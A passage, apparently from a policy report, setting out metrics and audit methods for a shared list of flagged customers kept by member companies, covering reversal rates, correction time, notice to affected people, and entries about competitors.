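| Reversal rate | Share of entries withdrawn as wrong, after an appeal or a recheck | Almost no reversals in a system where few people receive notice |
| Time to correct an error everywhere | Days from the decision that an entry is wrong until the last recipient confirms deletion | A good average that hides a few very slow recipients |
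| Notice | Share of affected people told, and the delay | Extensions in most cases |
| Entries about competitors | Share that concern members' competitors or those companies' staff | A rise soon after a competitor releases a strong model |

The auditor should collect these figures from each company separately and publish only totals, so that members don't learn how their rivals treat particular customers.

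The reversal rate is easy to misread because a company can lower it by making appeals difficult. An auditor can avoid this problem by re-examining a random sample of entries. If 10 out of 200 are wrong, the estimated error rate is 5%, and the true rate is probably between about 2% and 8%. That is precise enough to tell a careful system from a careless one, and reviewing 200 entries would take one person a few months at most.

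The auditor should also decide who counts as a competitor, since members could otherwise describe a rival as a security threat and leave it out of the count. A high share of entries about competitors wouldn't prove abuse, so the auditor would have to read those entries in full and check whether the conduct would be as dangerous from a non-competitor.
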